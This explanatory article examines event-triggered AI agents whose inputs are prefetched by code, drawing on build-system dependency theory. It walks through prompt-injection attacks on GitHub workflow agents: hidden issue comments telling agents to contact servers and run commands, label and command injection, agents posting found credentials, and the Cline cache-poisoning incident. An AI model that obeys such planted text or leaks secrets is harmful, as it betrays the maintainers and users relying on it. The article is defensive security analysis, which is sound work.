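# AI agents whose inputs are fixed by the event that triggers them

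## What it means for an event to fix an agent's inputs

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works on a task by calling other software, for example to search files, read a web page or send a message. Many agents start when a person types a request, while others start when an event occurs, such as a customer filing a bug report, an email arriving or a monitoring system raising an alarm. Some of these event-driven agents read only what ordinary code has gathered for the event, and others search, follow links and open files as they go. Choosing the material in advance limits whose text can reach the model, but it can also leave out something the task needs.

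The simplest case is a workflow that labels issues on GitHub, the site where many software projects keep their code. Users report bugs there by opening an "issue", a page with a title and a body of text. In *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) describe an automated workflow that they adapted from the repository of OpenAI's coding agent Codex. When somebody opens an issue, GitHub starts a job that copies the title and body into a prompt asking for suitable labels. The model reads the prompt and, without needing to look anything up, returns short structured text that names some labels. A later job parses that text and attaches the labels with an ordinary command.

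The *triggering event* is what starts an agent run, here the opening of the issue. GitHub's *Events that trigger workflows* lists twenty kinds of activity for issues alone, including editing, closing and pinning, and any of them starts the workflow unless its author narrows the list. The *event payload* is the data the platform delivers with the event. For an opened issue, the sample in GitHub's *Webhook events and payloads* contains the word "opened", the issue, the repository and the account that caused the event.

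A *tool call* is less exotic than it sounds. As the software company HumanLayer explains in *12 Factor Agents*, the model outputs structured text, ordinary code carries out the matching action, and the result goes back into the model's context, meaning the text it works from at the next step. He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, write the loop down formally. At step t the context is

H_t = (T, A_1 … A_{t−1}, O_1 … O_{t−1}),

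where T is the user's task, the A's are the actions so far and the O's are the observations, that is, whatever the tool calls returned. The model produces the next action from H_t, and the loop stops when an action contains no tool call.

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents in much the same way, as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". A labeller that returns one line of text and stops hardly meets that definition. Wang and colleagues examined 1,033 add-ons for GitHub workflows and classed 160 as agentic and 572 as merely assisted by a language model. But the question of what gets into the prompt is the same for both kinds of system, and Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) notes that "agent" has no settled definition, so the word can cover both.

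*Prefetch* means gathering an agent's material with ordinary code before the model starts. One of the simplest forms is copying the title and body into the prompt. *Runtime retrieval* means fetching material during the run, where the model's output or a similarity search decides what to fetch. In the notation above, the observation O_t depends on the action A_t, which depends on every earlier observation, so what the agent reads at one step helps determine what it reads at the next. Similarity search, which returns the stored passages closest in meaning to a query, counts as runtime retrieval even though ordinary code can run it. This is because no one can tell from the event alone which passages it will return, and anyone able to add documents to the store can change the results.

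A *closed-world agent* reads only its fixed instructions and material that ordinary code selected from the event before the run. (The "closed-world assumption" of logic and databases, which treats any statement not known to be true as false, is a different idea.)

### The inputs as sets

For a triggering event e, let P(e) be the set of items that ordinary code prefetches and N(e) the set that the task needs. *Omission* is N(e) ∖ P(e), the needed items that the prefetch misses. *Excess* is P(e) ∖ N(e), the prefetched items that the task does not need. Let R(e) be everything the agent reads beyond its fixed instructions. The agent is *closed* when R(e) ⊆ P(e).

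Take an invented example. A user opens issue 412, "Export to PDF crashes again", and the agent's task is to label it and to flag it if it duplicates an earlier report. The body mentions that the crash resembles issue 388 and links to a crash log on another site. The workflow's author, who wrote the prefetch months ago, had it collect the repository's labels and the titles of the last twenty issues. Then:

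P(e) = {title, body, label list, recent titles}

N(e) = {title, body, label list, issue 388, crash log}

The omission is {issue 388, crash log} and the excess is {recent titles}. The agent is closed if it reads nothing outside P(e), however badly P(e) fits the task. The condition doesn't involve N(e), so a closed agent can have too little information or far too much. For example, code that loads an entire repository into the prompt for every event satisfies the definition.

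N(e) is somewhat idealised, because two different sets of items might serve equally well, such as one with the crash log and one with a copy of the error message that someone pasted into issue 388. In practice, it matters more whether anyone can work out N(e) from the event before the run. Designers of build tools know this as the difference between static and dynamic dependencies. For issue 412, nobody can work out N(e) without reading the body. Issue 388 may itself cite a proposed fix, which cites a web page, and the only way to find the length of such a *reference chain* (a series of items in which each points to the next) is to follow it.

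A little more input than the agent needs is mostly harmless, but excess can make the agent less accurate. Anthropic reports that all models recall information less accurately as their context grows, though the decline is steeper in some than in others. Excess input is also a security risk, because the twenty recent titles may come from twenty strangers, each of whom has then written part of the prompt.

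The condition R(e) ⊆ P(e) is stricter than it looks, because agent software also loads *ambient inputs*, which it picks up by itself though the workflow author never listed them. *What's in Your Agent's Context?* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2026) studied twelve widely used agent programs and found that such programs put memory files, directory listings and recent commit messages (the notes that programmers attach to changes in code) into the context. Some of this material arrives at launch, before any tool call, so an agent with no search tool and no web access can still fail to be closed.

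### Four arrangements, from closed to open

| Arrangement | What selects the material | What the agent reads for issue 412 | Closed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payload only | The platform | Title, body | Yes |
| Payload plus fixed queries | Code, with the same queries each time | Title, body, label list, recent titles | Yes |
| Links followed by code to a set depth | Code, from addresses in the payload | Title, body, issue 388, crash log | Yes |
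| Retrieval steered by the model | The model's output, step by step | Title, body, then whatever it requests | No |

Fixed queries are a common compromise. In GitHub's *DeterministicOps*, a guide to mixing scripted steps with an agent, the example workflow runs when a developer tags a new version of the software. A script fetches the release details and up to a hundred merged pull requests (proposed code changes accepted by the maintainers) and saves them as files. The agent then writes the release highlights from those files. The limit of one hundred is the workflow's only guess at N(e). If a release follows 130 merged changes, the script misses at least thirty of them. If it follows twelve, the script can fetch up to 88 that don't belong in the notes. Queries also run slightly after the event, so they can return text that someone has edited in between.

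Having code follow links would fix the omission for issue 412, but the number of added items rises quickly with depth. If every item cites five others, following links one step adds 5 items, two steps add 30 and three steps add 155, most of them probably unnecessary. Following links would also let a stranger who opens an issue decide which outside pages end up in the prompt, by linking to them. The agent would still be closed by the definition, because code selects everything before the model starts.

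Documented examples of exactly this arrangement are hard to find. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) describes a similar system called Baya, in which a generated program visits the website and processes the pages, mostly with operations such as matching, filtering and sorting. In 616 of 627 executions (98.2 per cent), no retrieved website content reached a language model during the run. Code can therefore do much of the navigating, at least on the sites tested. Unlike Baya in most of those runs, an agent whose code follows links would normally go on to read the pages.

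When the model steers retrieval, the event only starts the run. Anthropic's *Introducing routines in Claude Code* (2026), an announcement about its coding agent, gives the example of a monitoring service that sends an alert. The agent starts from the alert, pulls the record of the failing request, compares it with recent software releases and drafts a fix. No fixed query would reliably find the right release, because the choice depends on what the record contains. *ARGUS* (2026), a paper on defending agents against planted instructions, points out that many requests leave key decisions open, such as which bill to pay, and the agent must make them based on what it reads along the way. Anthropic says the drawbacks include slower runs and that an agent can waste context on dead ends. It suggests that a hybrid may work best in some settings, with some material loaded up front and the rest retrieved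 by the agent.

### What runtime retrieval gives an attacker

*Indirect prompt injection* means planting instructions in content that an agent reads, to make it act for the attacker. The attack works because a model receives its operator's instructions and a stranger's web page as one sequence of text, and cannot reliably tell which parts it should obey. Definitions differ on how the content reaches the agent. The Frontier Model Forum ties the indirect kind to external sources that a system "retrieves", and He and colleagues tie it to observations that tool calls return. Neither wording comfortably fits a hostile bug report that the platform itself delivers. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from NIST, the US government's standards institute, refers more broadly to malicious instructions in "data that may be ingested by an AI agent". This broader definition is more useful here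 because it also covers the bug report.

Runtime retrieval helps such an attacker in three ways. First, it provides a way to get text into the agent's context. Second, the attacker doesn't need to take part in the triggering event, and can leave a document, an email or a web page where the agent is likely to look. Third, once the attacker alters one observation (O_t in the notation of He and colleagues), the altered text stays in the context from which the model produces every later action.

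Retrieval also lets a model influenced by planted text request files that the user's task doesn't need. The model is limited only by the agent's *read scope*, which is everything the agent's credentials and tools let it read. A closed-world agent is limited to P(e), which may be far smaller.

It also offers a way to send data out, which is easier to overlook. A request for a web page is also a message to whoever runs the server, so an agent that composes its own addresses can leak private data by writing it into one. The Frontier Model Forum describes a countermeasure that stops agents from automatically opening addresses that are not already publicly indexed. The risk is lower when code follows links from the payload, because those addresses existed before the model read anything private.

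The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, gave the usual name, the *lethal trifecta*, to the dangerous combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. Willison argues that an attacker can easily trick an agent with all three into fetching private data and sending it away. One of Willison's examples is a set of GitHub tools that could read private repositories and public issues, which anyone can write, and could create pull requests that exposed what they had read. Willison considers filters that catch 95 per cent of attacks inadequate because an attacker can keep rephrasing, and argues that the only safe course for people who assemble their own tools is to avoid the combination.

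That advice has held up reasonably well. In June 2026 the Frontier Model Forum called research on prompt injection "still maturing". It listed a ban on combining all three properties as one proposed mitigation for higher-risk uses, but warned that this makes agents less useful. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos makes a similar point in *Inside the lethal trifecta*, writing that the agents people want are the ones that read their data, take in outside material and act on it.

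Fixing an agent's inputs stops the model from steering requests for data, but the agent can still have the full trifecta of untrusted text, private data and an outward channel. Suppose the prefetch for a customer's complaint includes that customer's private account record, and the agent replies in a public forum. All three are then present, even though the model retrieved nothing.

### What closed inputs leave open

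An attacker may write the event that triggers the agent. Wang and colleagues built a program that traces outsiders' text through workflow files, and ran it on 13,392 workflows that use AI add-ons. It flagged 519 possible vulnerabilities. They confirmed that 496 of these could be exploited by someone with no special rights in the repository, who could only do things like open an issue, propose a change or post a comment. In every case the hostile text arrives with the event, so even a perfectly closed agent would read it. *Canary*, from GitHub's research group GitHub Next, refers to a real incident that began when an AI triage workflow read an injection in an issue title and ended with an extra AI agent installed on developers' machines.

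The definition also doesn't cover an agent's actions. Two labellers can have the same P(e) while one returns text that code checks against a list of eight labels and the other can run any command with the repository's credentials. A hostile issue can make the first return a wrong label and may make the second leak the credentials. The "Agents Rule of Two", a generalisation of the trifecta that McKerchar describes, is meant to fill this gap. Under this rule, an agent should do at most two of three things: process untrusted input, access sensitive systems and change anything outside itself.

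Limiting an agent's tools helps against only some attacks. He et al. distinguish attacks that need an extra tool, such as a payment function in an agent that only has to summarise email, from attacks that use the tools the task already requires. An agent that has to summarise a document and publish the result can publish what an attacker wants under its owner's name without any extra tools, even if its inputs are closed.

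## Build tools: when a task's inputs can be listed in advance

Programmers had to work out sets like N(e) long before AI agents existed. A *build tool* turns a program's source files into something a computer can run, and after an edit it should redo only the steps that the edit affects. That requires knowing what each step reads, which programmers call the step's *dependencies*. Dependencies are *static* if someone can list them before the step runs, and *dynamic* if the list depends on what the step reads as it runs.

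Make, one of the most widely used build tools, works from lists that programmers write by hand. A typical rule names a file to produce (util.o), the files it depends on (util.h and util.c) and the command that produces it. Much as with a prefetch, the rule's author decides in advance what the command needs. Make does not check whether the command reads anything else.

*Build Systems à la Carte* (Mokhov, Mitchell and Peyton Jones, 2018) describes Make and several other tools, including Excel, in one framework. The paper counts Excel as a build tool because it recalculates formulas when cells change, much as Make rebuilds programs when source files change. Spreadsheets also make the difference between static and dynamic dependencies easy to see.

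### Static and dynamic dependencies

In this framework a *task* is a recipe for computing one value from others. Without the wrapper that the programming language Haskell requires, its type is

`Task c k v = forall f. c f => (k -> f v) -> f v`

Here k stands for keys, such as cell names or filenames, and v for the values stored under them. The part in brackets, k -> f v, is a function that takes a key and gets its value, which Mokhov and colleagues call *fetch*. The last f v is the task's result. A task is therefore a function that takes *fetch* and produces a result, and it can get data only by calling *fetch*.

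The letter f stands for the setting in which the fetching happens. Because the type begins with "forall f", whoever runs the task chooses that setting. It can be a real lookup or a dry run that records the keys without returning values. The letter c limits what the task may do with fetched values. It can be *Applicative* or *Monad*, two terms from functional programming. If c is *Applicative*, the task can combine fetched values into a result but cannot use them to choose what to fetch next, which *Monad* allows.

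Suppose cell A1 holds 10, cell A2 holds 20 and cell B1 holds the formula A1 + A2. The task for B1 fetches A1 and A2 and adds them. A build tool can find the task's dependencies by running it with a fetch function that records each key and returns no value. This produces the list "A1, A2" without doing the addition, since there are no numbers to add. The list is complete because an applicative task fetches the same keys whatever values the cells hold.

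The formula in B1 could instead be INDIRECT("A" & C1), with 1 in cell C1. Excel's INDIRECT function takes a cell's name as text and returns that cell's value. The task fetches C1, gets 1, joins it to the letter A and fetches A1, so B1 shows 10. Its dependencies are C1 and A1. If someone changes C1 to 2, the dependencies become C1 and A2, though the formula hasn't changed. A dry run gets as far as C1 and then fails, because it has no value to join to the letter A.

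No analysis of the formula alone, however clever, can always list the correct inputs. Suppose two spreadsheets differ only in C1, which holds 1 in one and 2 in the other. Such an analysis gives the same list for both, but the correct lists differ, so it is wrong about at least one of them. An analysis that also reads C1 can get both right, but reading C1 is already the first step of the task. Mokhov and colleagues add that C1 might itself be the result of a long chain of calculations, in which case its value becomes available only during the build. Running the task on real data and recording what it fetches always gives the exact list, but by then it is too late to prefetch anything.

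A more practical example is packing a program for release. The build joins two lists to produce release.txt, which names every file that belongs in the package. The packing step has to read release.txt and then every file it names. Make's rules cannot express this, so programmers use workarounds such as splitting the build into phases. Shake, a newer build tool, suspends the packing step once the names are known, brings those files up to date and then resumes the step. Excel instead abandons a calculation when it needs a cell that isn't ready, calculates that cell and restarts the original calculation. An agent with runtime retrieval resembles Shake because it pauses for each tool call and then continues with the result.

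Mitchell (2014) observed that every build tool limited to static dependencies seems to have some way to extend its power. In Make, for example, a programmer can insert a file's contents into the rules before Make works out the dependencies. People who write prefetch steps for agents may well face the same pressure when an event requires an input they didn't list.

### Lists that are too long or too short

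Many tasks lie between the sum and the INDIRECT formula. The formula IF(C1=1, B2, A2) returns B2 if C1 is 1 and A2 otherwise. You can't tell from the formula alone whether it will read A2 or B2, but it can only read cells that it mentions. *Selective Applicative Functors* (Mokhov, Lukyanov and colleagues, 2019) introduced an abstraction for such cases, in which the programmer declares every possible effect in advance and the program selects among them as it runs. Mokhov, Mitchell and Peyton Jones (2020) then added *Selective* tasks to the build framework, between the applicative and the monadic ones.

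For a selective task, an analysis can produce two lists. The *over-approximation* contains everything the task might read, here C1, B2 and A2. The *under-approximation* contains only things it is certain to read, here C1. In a larger example from Debian's *Build.hs*, a copy of the example code for the 2019 paper, a task reads A1 and A2 and then one of C5, C6, D5 and D6, depending on which of A1 and A2 are odd. Each run reads three cells, but the over-approximation lists all six and the under-approximation lists only A1. The under-approximation omits A2, which every run reads, because the method drops everything after a condition, including reads that happen whether or not the condition is true.

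An agent that prefetches the over-approximation gets every input it needs, plus some it doesn't, which in this example are three of the six cells. Prefetching the under-approximation avoids unneeded inputs but can miss needed ones. The INDIRECT formula also has an over-approximation, but it is hardly useful. If C1 can hold any row number, the list contains every cell in column A, more than a million in current versions of Excel. The equivalent for an agent is loading an entire repository into its prompt.

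An over-approximation can also serve as the agent's read scope. The agent could start with the short list and be allowed to fetch further items only from the long one. Such an agent isn't closed, but an attacker who influences the model still can't make it read anything outside the long list. *From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs* (2026), a survey of agent workflows, describes a similar arrangement for workflow steps, where a system activates or prunes parts of a fixed larger graph.

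In builds, a missing dependency is usually worse than a redundant one. Bazel's *Dependencies*, a page from the manual of Google's build tool, requires the declared dependencies to include all the actual ones, but warns against declaring many more, since redundant ones can make builds slower and programs larger. A missing dependency may go unnoticed for a long time. In the manual's example, package `a` uses packages `b` and `c`, but its author declares only `b`. The build still works because `b` happens to depend on `c`. Later somebody rewrites `b` without `c`, and `a` stops working although nobody has changed it. An omission from a prefetch can go unnoticed in the same way. If users paste the error message into the issue, nobody notices that the prefetch leaves out linked crash logs until someone posts only the link.

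Even static lists are hard to write correctly. *Detecting Build Dependency Errors in Incremental Builds* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents a checker that compares the dependencies programmers declared with the files that builds actually use. It finds those files partly by tracing file operations. Across 240 code changes in 12 projects, the checker detected 1,635 missing dependencies and 663 redundant ones, with 32 false positives. In one project, the rules listed the source files but none of the header files they include, so editing a header would not trigger the necessary rebuild. A compiler can print the headers that a source file includes, so at least some of these omissions were avoidable.

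A designer could do something similar with an agent by letting it retrieve freely for a few hundred past events, logging what it opened and comparing the log with a proposed prefetch. The log would only be a rough guide to N(e), because the agent may open irrelevant things and miss things it needed.

### The reconnaissance pass

Database researchers found a way to handle dynamic dependencies while still listing everything before the main run. *Calvin* (Thomson, Diamond and colleagues, 2012) describes a system for databases spread over many machines. It handles *transactions*, groups of reads and writes that must take effect together or not at all. Calvin puts the transactions in a fixed order before executing them, and each one must declare in advance every record it will read or write so that the system can lock those records in the right order.

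Some transactions, however, must read data to find out which records they will touch. A payment might identify a customer by surname, for instance, so the system has to look up the surname before it knows which account to change. For such a transaction, Calvin first runs a lightweight, read-only *reconnaissance query* that performs all the lookups, and uses the results as the declaration for the real transaction. Because the data may have changed in the meantime, the system rechecks the lookups when the transaction runs and restarts the process if the list of records is no longer valid.

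Frequent restarts would make this scheme inefficient, but Thomson and colleagues expect them to be rare. The lookups typically use indexes, and database designers seldom index fields that change often. They commonly index product names, for example, but rarely the quantity in stock. In TPC-C, a standard database benchmark, nothing modifies the index that payments may depend on, so payments never restart.

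A reconnaissance pass could also work for some agents. In a simple version, code follows the links in issue 412 before the agent starts.

A model could list the inputs instead, which would be a narrow form of runtime retrieval. This model reads only the event, code can check its list against an over-approximation of the task's inputs, and the main agent reads nothing outside that list. A hostile issue can influence which items are listed, but it can't add items that the check excludes.

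Calvin's recheck would need some adapting. Repeating a database lookup on unchanged data gives the same answer, so a different answer means the data has changed. But a model may list different items on two readings of the same issue, so having code compare the issue's text before and after would be more reliable.

### A test for agent tasks

For agent tasks, whether code can name the next read without interpreting what the last one returned matters more than whether the dependencies are static or dynamic. The release package has dynamic dependencies, since nobody knows what goes into it until release.txt exists. Yet a few lines of code can read release.txt and fetch every file on it, because each line is a filename. Code can also copy an issue number out of a text without interpreting it, but deciding that "it broke after the update" refers to Tuesday's release requires interpretation. If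 code can name every read without interpretation, it can gather all the inputs, and a closed agent need not miss anything.

To label a new issue, an agent needs the title, the body and the list of labels, and code can identify all three as soon as the event arrives. But if the agent also has to spot duplicates, code can't select the relevant old issues in advance, because that requires understanding what they are about. It could prefetch every earlier issue instead, which may be practical for a project with fifty issues but not for one with fifty thousand.

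The inputs for summarising a release can mostly be listed in advance, for the same reason as those for packing one. Code can find the previous version, list the changes merged since then and fetch each description. The number of reads varies, but no step requires judgement. The limit of one hundred pull requests in GitHub's example is therefore the workflow author's choice; the script could have read the whole list, at the expense of a longer prompt. Some descriptions will still be incomplete, such as "same fix as last month", and somebody or something will have to work out which fix that was.

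Only some of the inputs for reviewing a proposed change to a program can be listed in advance. The event identifies the changed files, and programming tools can often find the places that call a changed function. The workflow's author can also add conditions, such as including the database documentation if the change touches the database, or the security policy if it touches the login page. These are selective dependencies, so the author can list all the possible inputs and either load them all or write code to choose among them. But a good reviewer may also ask whether the change undoes an earlier fix or breaks a rule the developers agreed on in a discussion, and the changed lines may not point to that fix or discussion.

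The inputs for finding the cause of a failure can't be listed in advance, because choosing what to read next depends on understanding the previous result. Suppose an error record shows that a payment service timed out. An investigator might then check the database log, find a sudden rise in requests, and turn to the software released that morning. A list of every input that might be needed would cover more or less everything the organisation has, including all its logs, code and recent changes. A first pass to work out what to read would be little help, because that is most of the job.

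A task can have a fixed plan even if its inputs can't be listed in advance. For example, an agent can commit to reading a bill and then paying it without knowing what the bill will contain.

### Where agents differ from builds

The INDIRECT formula has dynamic dependencies, but once C1 has a value there is exactly one cell to read next. Likewise, the code of any monadic build task determines what to fetch once the earlier values are known. Ordinary language rarely determines the next input so precisely. Given "Export to PDF crashes again", a model might reasonably read earlier crash reports, the export code or recent changes to a font library. It may read all three and still not detect that the cause lies elsewhere. In that case N(e) is unknown before and during the run, and perhaps afterwards.

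A missing input is also harder to notice in an agent's output. A compiler that can't find a file normally stops with an error message that names it. A model that wasn't given the crash log can still return a plausible label or a confident diagnosis.

A record of one run also doesn't reliably predict the next. *ChainFuzzer* (2026), a paper on finding security flaws in agents, notes that similar inputs can lead to different sequences of tool calls, because the model chooses the tools and their arguments during the run. *AgentFlow* (2026), which maps the dependencies in agent programs, lists the model's probabilistic outputs as one reason those dependencies are hard to determine from source code. Old records are very useful to build tools. Excel starts from the order of calculation that worked last time, and Shake uses the dependency graph from the previous build. This works partly because people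 rebuild the same program repeatedly, whereas the issue that triggers an agent's next run may have nothing to do with the previous one.

Unneeded inputs also do more harm to an agent than to a build, where a redundant dependency mainly wastes time and space. Build engineers prefer a list that is slightly too long, but this works for an agent only if the extra inputs are few and come from people the agent's owner trusts.

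## An issue labeller that reads only the issue

The labelling workflow in OpenAI's Codex repository, which Wang and colleagues simplified for their main example, comes close to the ideal task for a closed-world agent. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Issue Labeler* worked like this:

1. A user opens an issue, and GitHub starts the workflow. (Someone with permission to label issues can also start it by adding a special label to an existing one.)
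2. The first job downloads a copy of the repository and builds a prompt from fixed instructions, the issue's number, title and body, and the repository's name.
3. Codex reads the prompt and returns a list of labels in a structured format.
4. A second job, which doesn't run a model, checks that the reply contains a list and adds each label with an ordinary command.

The instructions define 24 labels. Codex must choose exactly one of three types (bug, enhancement or documentation), and can add one of six products and any of fifteen topics, such as "auth" for login problems. Most of the definitions depend on things a reporter would normally mention. For example, "windows-os" always applies if the issue mentions PowerShell. N(e) is therefore little more than the title, the body and the label definitions, and the prompt contains all three. If a report cites an earlier issue, Codex rarely needs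 to follow the reference, because the report's own text usually shows which product it concerns. OpenAI leaves the search for duplicates to a separate workflow.

Some issues still contain too little information to label, such as a screenshot with no description. The instructions OpenAI (2025) added in October told the model to return an empty list if no label fitted. A later version tells it to choose "bug" if unsure, so maintainers can't tell whether a "bug" label is a guess or well supported.

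The label definitions also go out of date, because they are part of the fixed instructions and developers update them by hand. In November 2025, one developer at OpenAI wrote that the old prompt "was becoming somewhat outdated". Two changes in February 2026 added labels for the desktop app and for safety checks. A fixed query could instead fetch the repository's current labels and descriptions at the start of each run. The agent would still be closed, and outsiders would gain no new way to influence it as long as only maintainers can edit the labels.

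### What the labeller could still read

The task needs only the payload and the instructions, but the workflow doesn't limit the agent to them. Codex is a coding agent that can open files and run commands, and the first job gives it a copy of the whole repository. That copy counts as prefetched material, though labelling needs almost none of it.

Commands can also reach data that nobody prefetched, such as other files on the machine. According to *Codex GitHub Action*, OpenAI's documentation for the add-on that runs Codex in workflows, the agent has broad access to GitHub's machines unless the workflow's author restricts it. The labeller leaves the relevant settings at their defaults. One default removes administrator rights before Codex starts, which protects secrets in the machine's memory, but Codex can still read files that an ordinary account can open. The labeller may well read only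 the issue in a typical run, but that depends on the model's behaviour.

By default, the add-on runs only for people who can change the repository. The labeller turns this restriction off, which is hard to avoid because its purpose is to label strangers' reports. The agent's tools and its copy of the repository would be easier to remove, since a plain call to a language model without them could choose labels from the same text.

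### Prompt-to-Agent and Prompt-to-Script

Wang and colleagues use the name *Agentic Workflow Injection* for the weakness that remains when an attacker writes the event. An outsider's text enters an agent's prompt through a workflow and then influences the agent or later steps, which run with the workflow's permissions. Wang and colleagues distinguish two patterns, and the Codex labeller has both.

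In *Prompt-to-Agent*, the hostile text influences what the agent does with its tools. The labeller's prompt contains the issue's title and body alongside the maintainers' instructions, so an injection in the title or body could make the model open files or run commands for the attacker, within the limits of its sandbox.

In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched 142.7 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments for text that agents receive but GitHub doesn't display to people. They found 43 attacks, 17 of them aimed at agents that sort new issues. One, in the Codex repository, was disguised as an update to the labeller's instructions, with directions to contact an outside server and run commands. Nine of the 43 named the target agent's real tools or output fields, so those attackers had evidently read the workflow files.

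Nakibly and Babo then replayed the attacks offline against five models. One small, fast model carried out 19 per cent of them, and removing the hidden comments stopped them all. This precaution is easy to take, but it doesn't affect hostile instructions in a visible title or paragraph, which the study didn't count.

In *Prompt-to-Script*, the hostile text influences the model's reply, and ordinary code then acts on that reply, so the model doesn't need any tools. In the Codex labeller, the second job adds whatever labels the reply contains. The required format is a list of text strings, and neither the format nor the script restricts them to the 24 labels in the instructions. A hostile issue could therefore cause the job to add some other label that exists in the repository.

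The script does have two good safeguards. It takes the issue number from the event instead of from the model, and it handles each label as data, so a label's text can't run as a command. Wang and colleagues found popular workflows that lacked one or the other. In an official example for Google's Gemini agent, the model returned the labels and the number of the issue to label. The code checked the labels but not the number, so an attacker could write an issue that changed the labels on somebody else's issue. More than 100 other workflows used this example or a close variant. Google fixed the example after the researchers reported the flaw.

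A template from GitHub had a worse flaw. A model wrote a short summary of an issue's title and body, and the workflow pasted that summary into a command. If the summary contained certain punctuation, part of it could run as a separate command with permission to change issues. An outsider might have taken control of the machine running the workflow, even though the model had no tools and read only the payload. GitHub corrected the template in late February 2026, but 93 of the workflows that Wang and colleagues flagged still used the old version.

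### Two counts of vulnerable workflows

Wang and colleagues found that only 21 of their 1,033 add-ons let a workflow's author control who can start the AI, and so exclude strangers. They used a language model to classify the add-ons' features and checked a sample by hand.

Once outsiders' text reaches a prompt, the researchers' detection program treats everything the model returns as under the attacker's influence. This is an over-approximation, like those in build tools. The program found a path for hostile text in 881 of the 13,392 workflows, which came from 10,792 repositories. An access check blocked the path in 362 of them, leaving the 519 possible vulnerabilities, of which the researchers confirmed 496 by hand.

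Of the 496 workflows, 419 had the Prompt-to-Script pattern, 103 had Prompt-to-Agent, and 26 of these had both. In 429, the hostile text could come from an issue's title or body. Almost four-fifths of the 496 used the same GitHub add-on, which only sends a prompt to a model and returns its answer. Taking away an agent's tools would therefore not fix most of these workflows.

"Exploitable" covers a wide range of harm here. In 391 cases an attacker could influence changes on GitHub, which range from labels and comments to more serious edits. In 307 cases the attacker could influence commands or tools. The 496 cases include OpenAI's labeller, and the company acknowledged the report about it.

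*Comment and Control* (Fendley, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a far higher count of 4,174 workflows that an attacker could hijack. It also started from a larger set of 112,568 workflows from repositories active in the previous year.

| | Wang and colleagues | Fendley and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Workflows examined | 13,392, all using AI add-ons | 112,568, from active repositories |
| Confirmation | Manual review of flagged workflows | Attacks on private copies with fake secrets |
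| Who may start the run | The attacker | The attacker or a maintainer |
| What counts | Influence over an agent's tools or a later script | Leaked secrets, unauthorised access or changes, or unauthorised requests |
| Result | 496 | 4,174 |

Fendley and colleagues built a program that works out how an outsider's text can reach an agent and what the agent can do after reading it. The program then runs the workflow in a private test repository and keeps rewriting the hostile text until the attack succeeds or it runs out of attempts. In a test for stolen credentials, the attack counts as successful only if one of the fake secrets appears somewhere an outsider could see it, even if the model agrees to help.

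Fendley and colleagues also consider attacks in which a maintainer starts the agent. An outsider might hide instructions in a harmless-looking comment, or edit the text after the maintainer has checked it. Wang and colleagues exclude workflows that only a maintainer can start, because they treat that condition as an effective guard. But Fendley and colleagues look for agents with tools and for attacks with serious consequences, so many of the plain-model workflows in the smaller count probably wouldn't qualify for theirs. Neither list is a subset of the other. Each result is 3.7 per cent of the workflows examined, but the match means little because one set contains only workflows with AI add-ons and the other doesn't appear to have that restriction.

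The attack tests also show how little protection a partial restriction on tools can provide. The researchers' main example, Google's Gemini add-on, allowed only certain commands, such as ones for displaying and searching files, and its prompt marked the user's text as untrusted. The agent still found credentials on the machine and posted them in a comment. In further tests, the program succeeded against all nine pairings of three add-ons with different models, taking an average of 2.3 to 6 attempts. The models included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are now more than a year old, so current models may take a different number of attempts.

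### The Cline incident

Cline is an AI coding tool with about five million installations. In December 2025 its developers added an agent to answer and sort new issues. Anyone could start it by opening an issue, and the issue's title went straight into the prompt, much as in the Codex labeller. But this agent had explicit permission to run commands, edit files and fetch web pages.

*Clinejection*, by the security researcher adnanthekhan, describes tests on a copy of Cline's repository. When an issue title contained hostile instructions, the model (Claude Opus 4.5) ran the researcher's code in every attempt. The workflow limited the agent's GitHub permissions, and the only secret the agent could reach directly was a key for Anthropic's service. However, workflows in a GitHub repository share a cache of downloaded files. Code in the triage workflow could replace files in that cache, and a nightly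 release workflow, which held the credentials for publishing Cline, would then run them.

adnanthekhan reported the problem privately on 1 January 2026, received no substantive reply, and published it on 9 February. Cline removed the triage workflow the same day. In messages that the researcher later published, Cline agreed that "the workflow design required hardening" and announced that it had replaced its credentials. It had in fact deleted the wrong token, meaning the wrong access key, and the exposed one still worked.

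On 17 February someone used the exposed token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program. GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026) records that this version contained an extra script that installed the AI agent OpenClaw. About eight hours after the release appeared, Cline told users to avoid it. Cline said its own program was unchanged in that release.

The token may have leaked through an issue title. GitHub Next repeats an account that traces the release back to one, but the researcher is more cautious. Failures in the release workflow between 31 January and 3 February suggest that someone had tampered with the shared files, and the triage agent is "the most obvious path", but the evidence doesn't show how the intruder got in. The tests showed that an issue title could have started the whole chain.

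In Cline's case too, hostile text could arrive with the event. The issue title was so dangerous because the agent could run code on a machine whose files a more privileged workflow would later rely on.

### Making a payload-only labeller safe

A safer version of the Codex labeller would send the issue's title, body and the label definitions to a model with no tools. Ordinary code would hold the API key and make the request, so the key would never enter the model's context. A separate job would apply the labels, as it does now. A hostile issue could still influence the model, but the model would have nothing to search and could act only through its reply.

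Secrets need to stay out of reach even if code checks every reply, because a valid reply can carry information. The labeller's rules allow three types, six products or none, and any combination of fifteen topics. That makes

3 × 7 × 2¹⁵ = 688,128

valid answers, or about 19 bits of information per issue. A random 40-character password made of letters and digits contains about 238 bits. In principle, an agent that could read such a password could reveal it through the public labels on thirteen issues. A limit on the number of labels would slow such a leak, but a model that never receives the password can't leak it at all.

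The script that applies the labels should accept only names on a fixed list. Wang and colleagues recommend this kind of strict check for any model output that later code uses. If the reply contains anything not on the list, the script can leave the issue unlabelled for a person to look at. The script should also keep taking the issue number from the event.

For public workflows, they instead suggest giving the agent only the issue's number and letting it fetch the text with a restricted command. This keeps a stranger's text out of the maintainers' instructions. But the model still reads that text, the agent now needs a tool, and the issue's author may edit it before the agent fetches it. For a labeller, which has no other need to retrieve anything, these drawbacks seem to outweigh the benefit.

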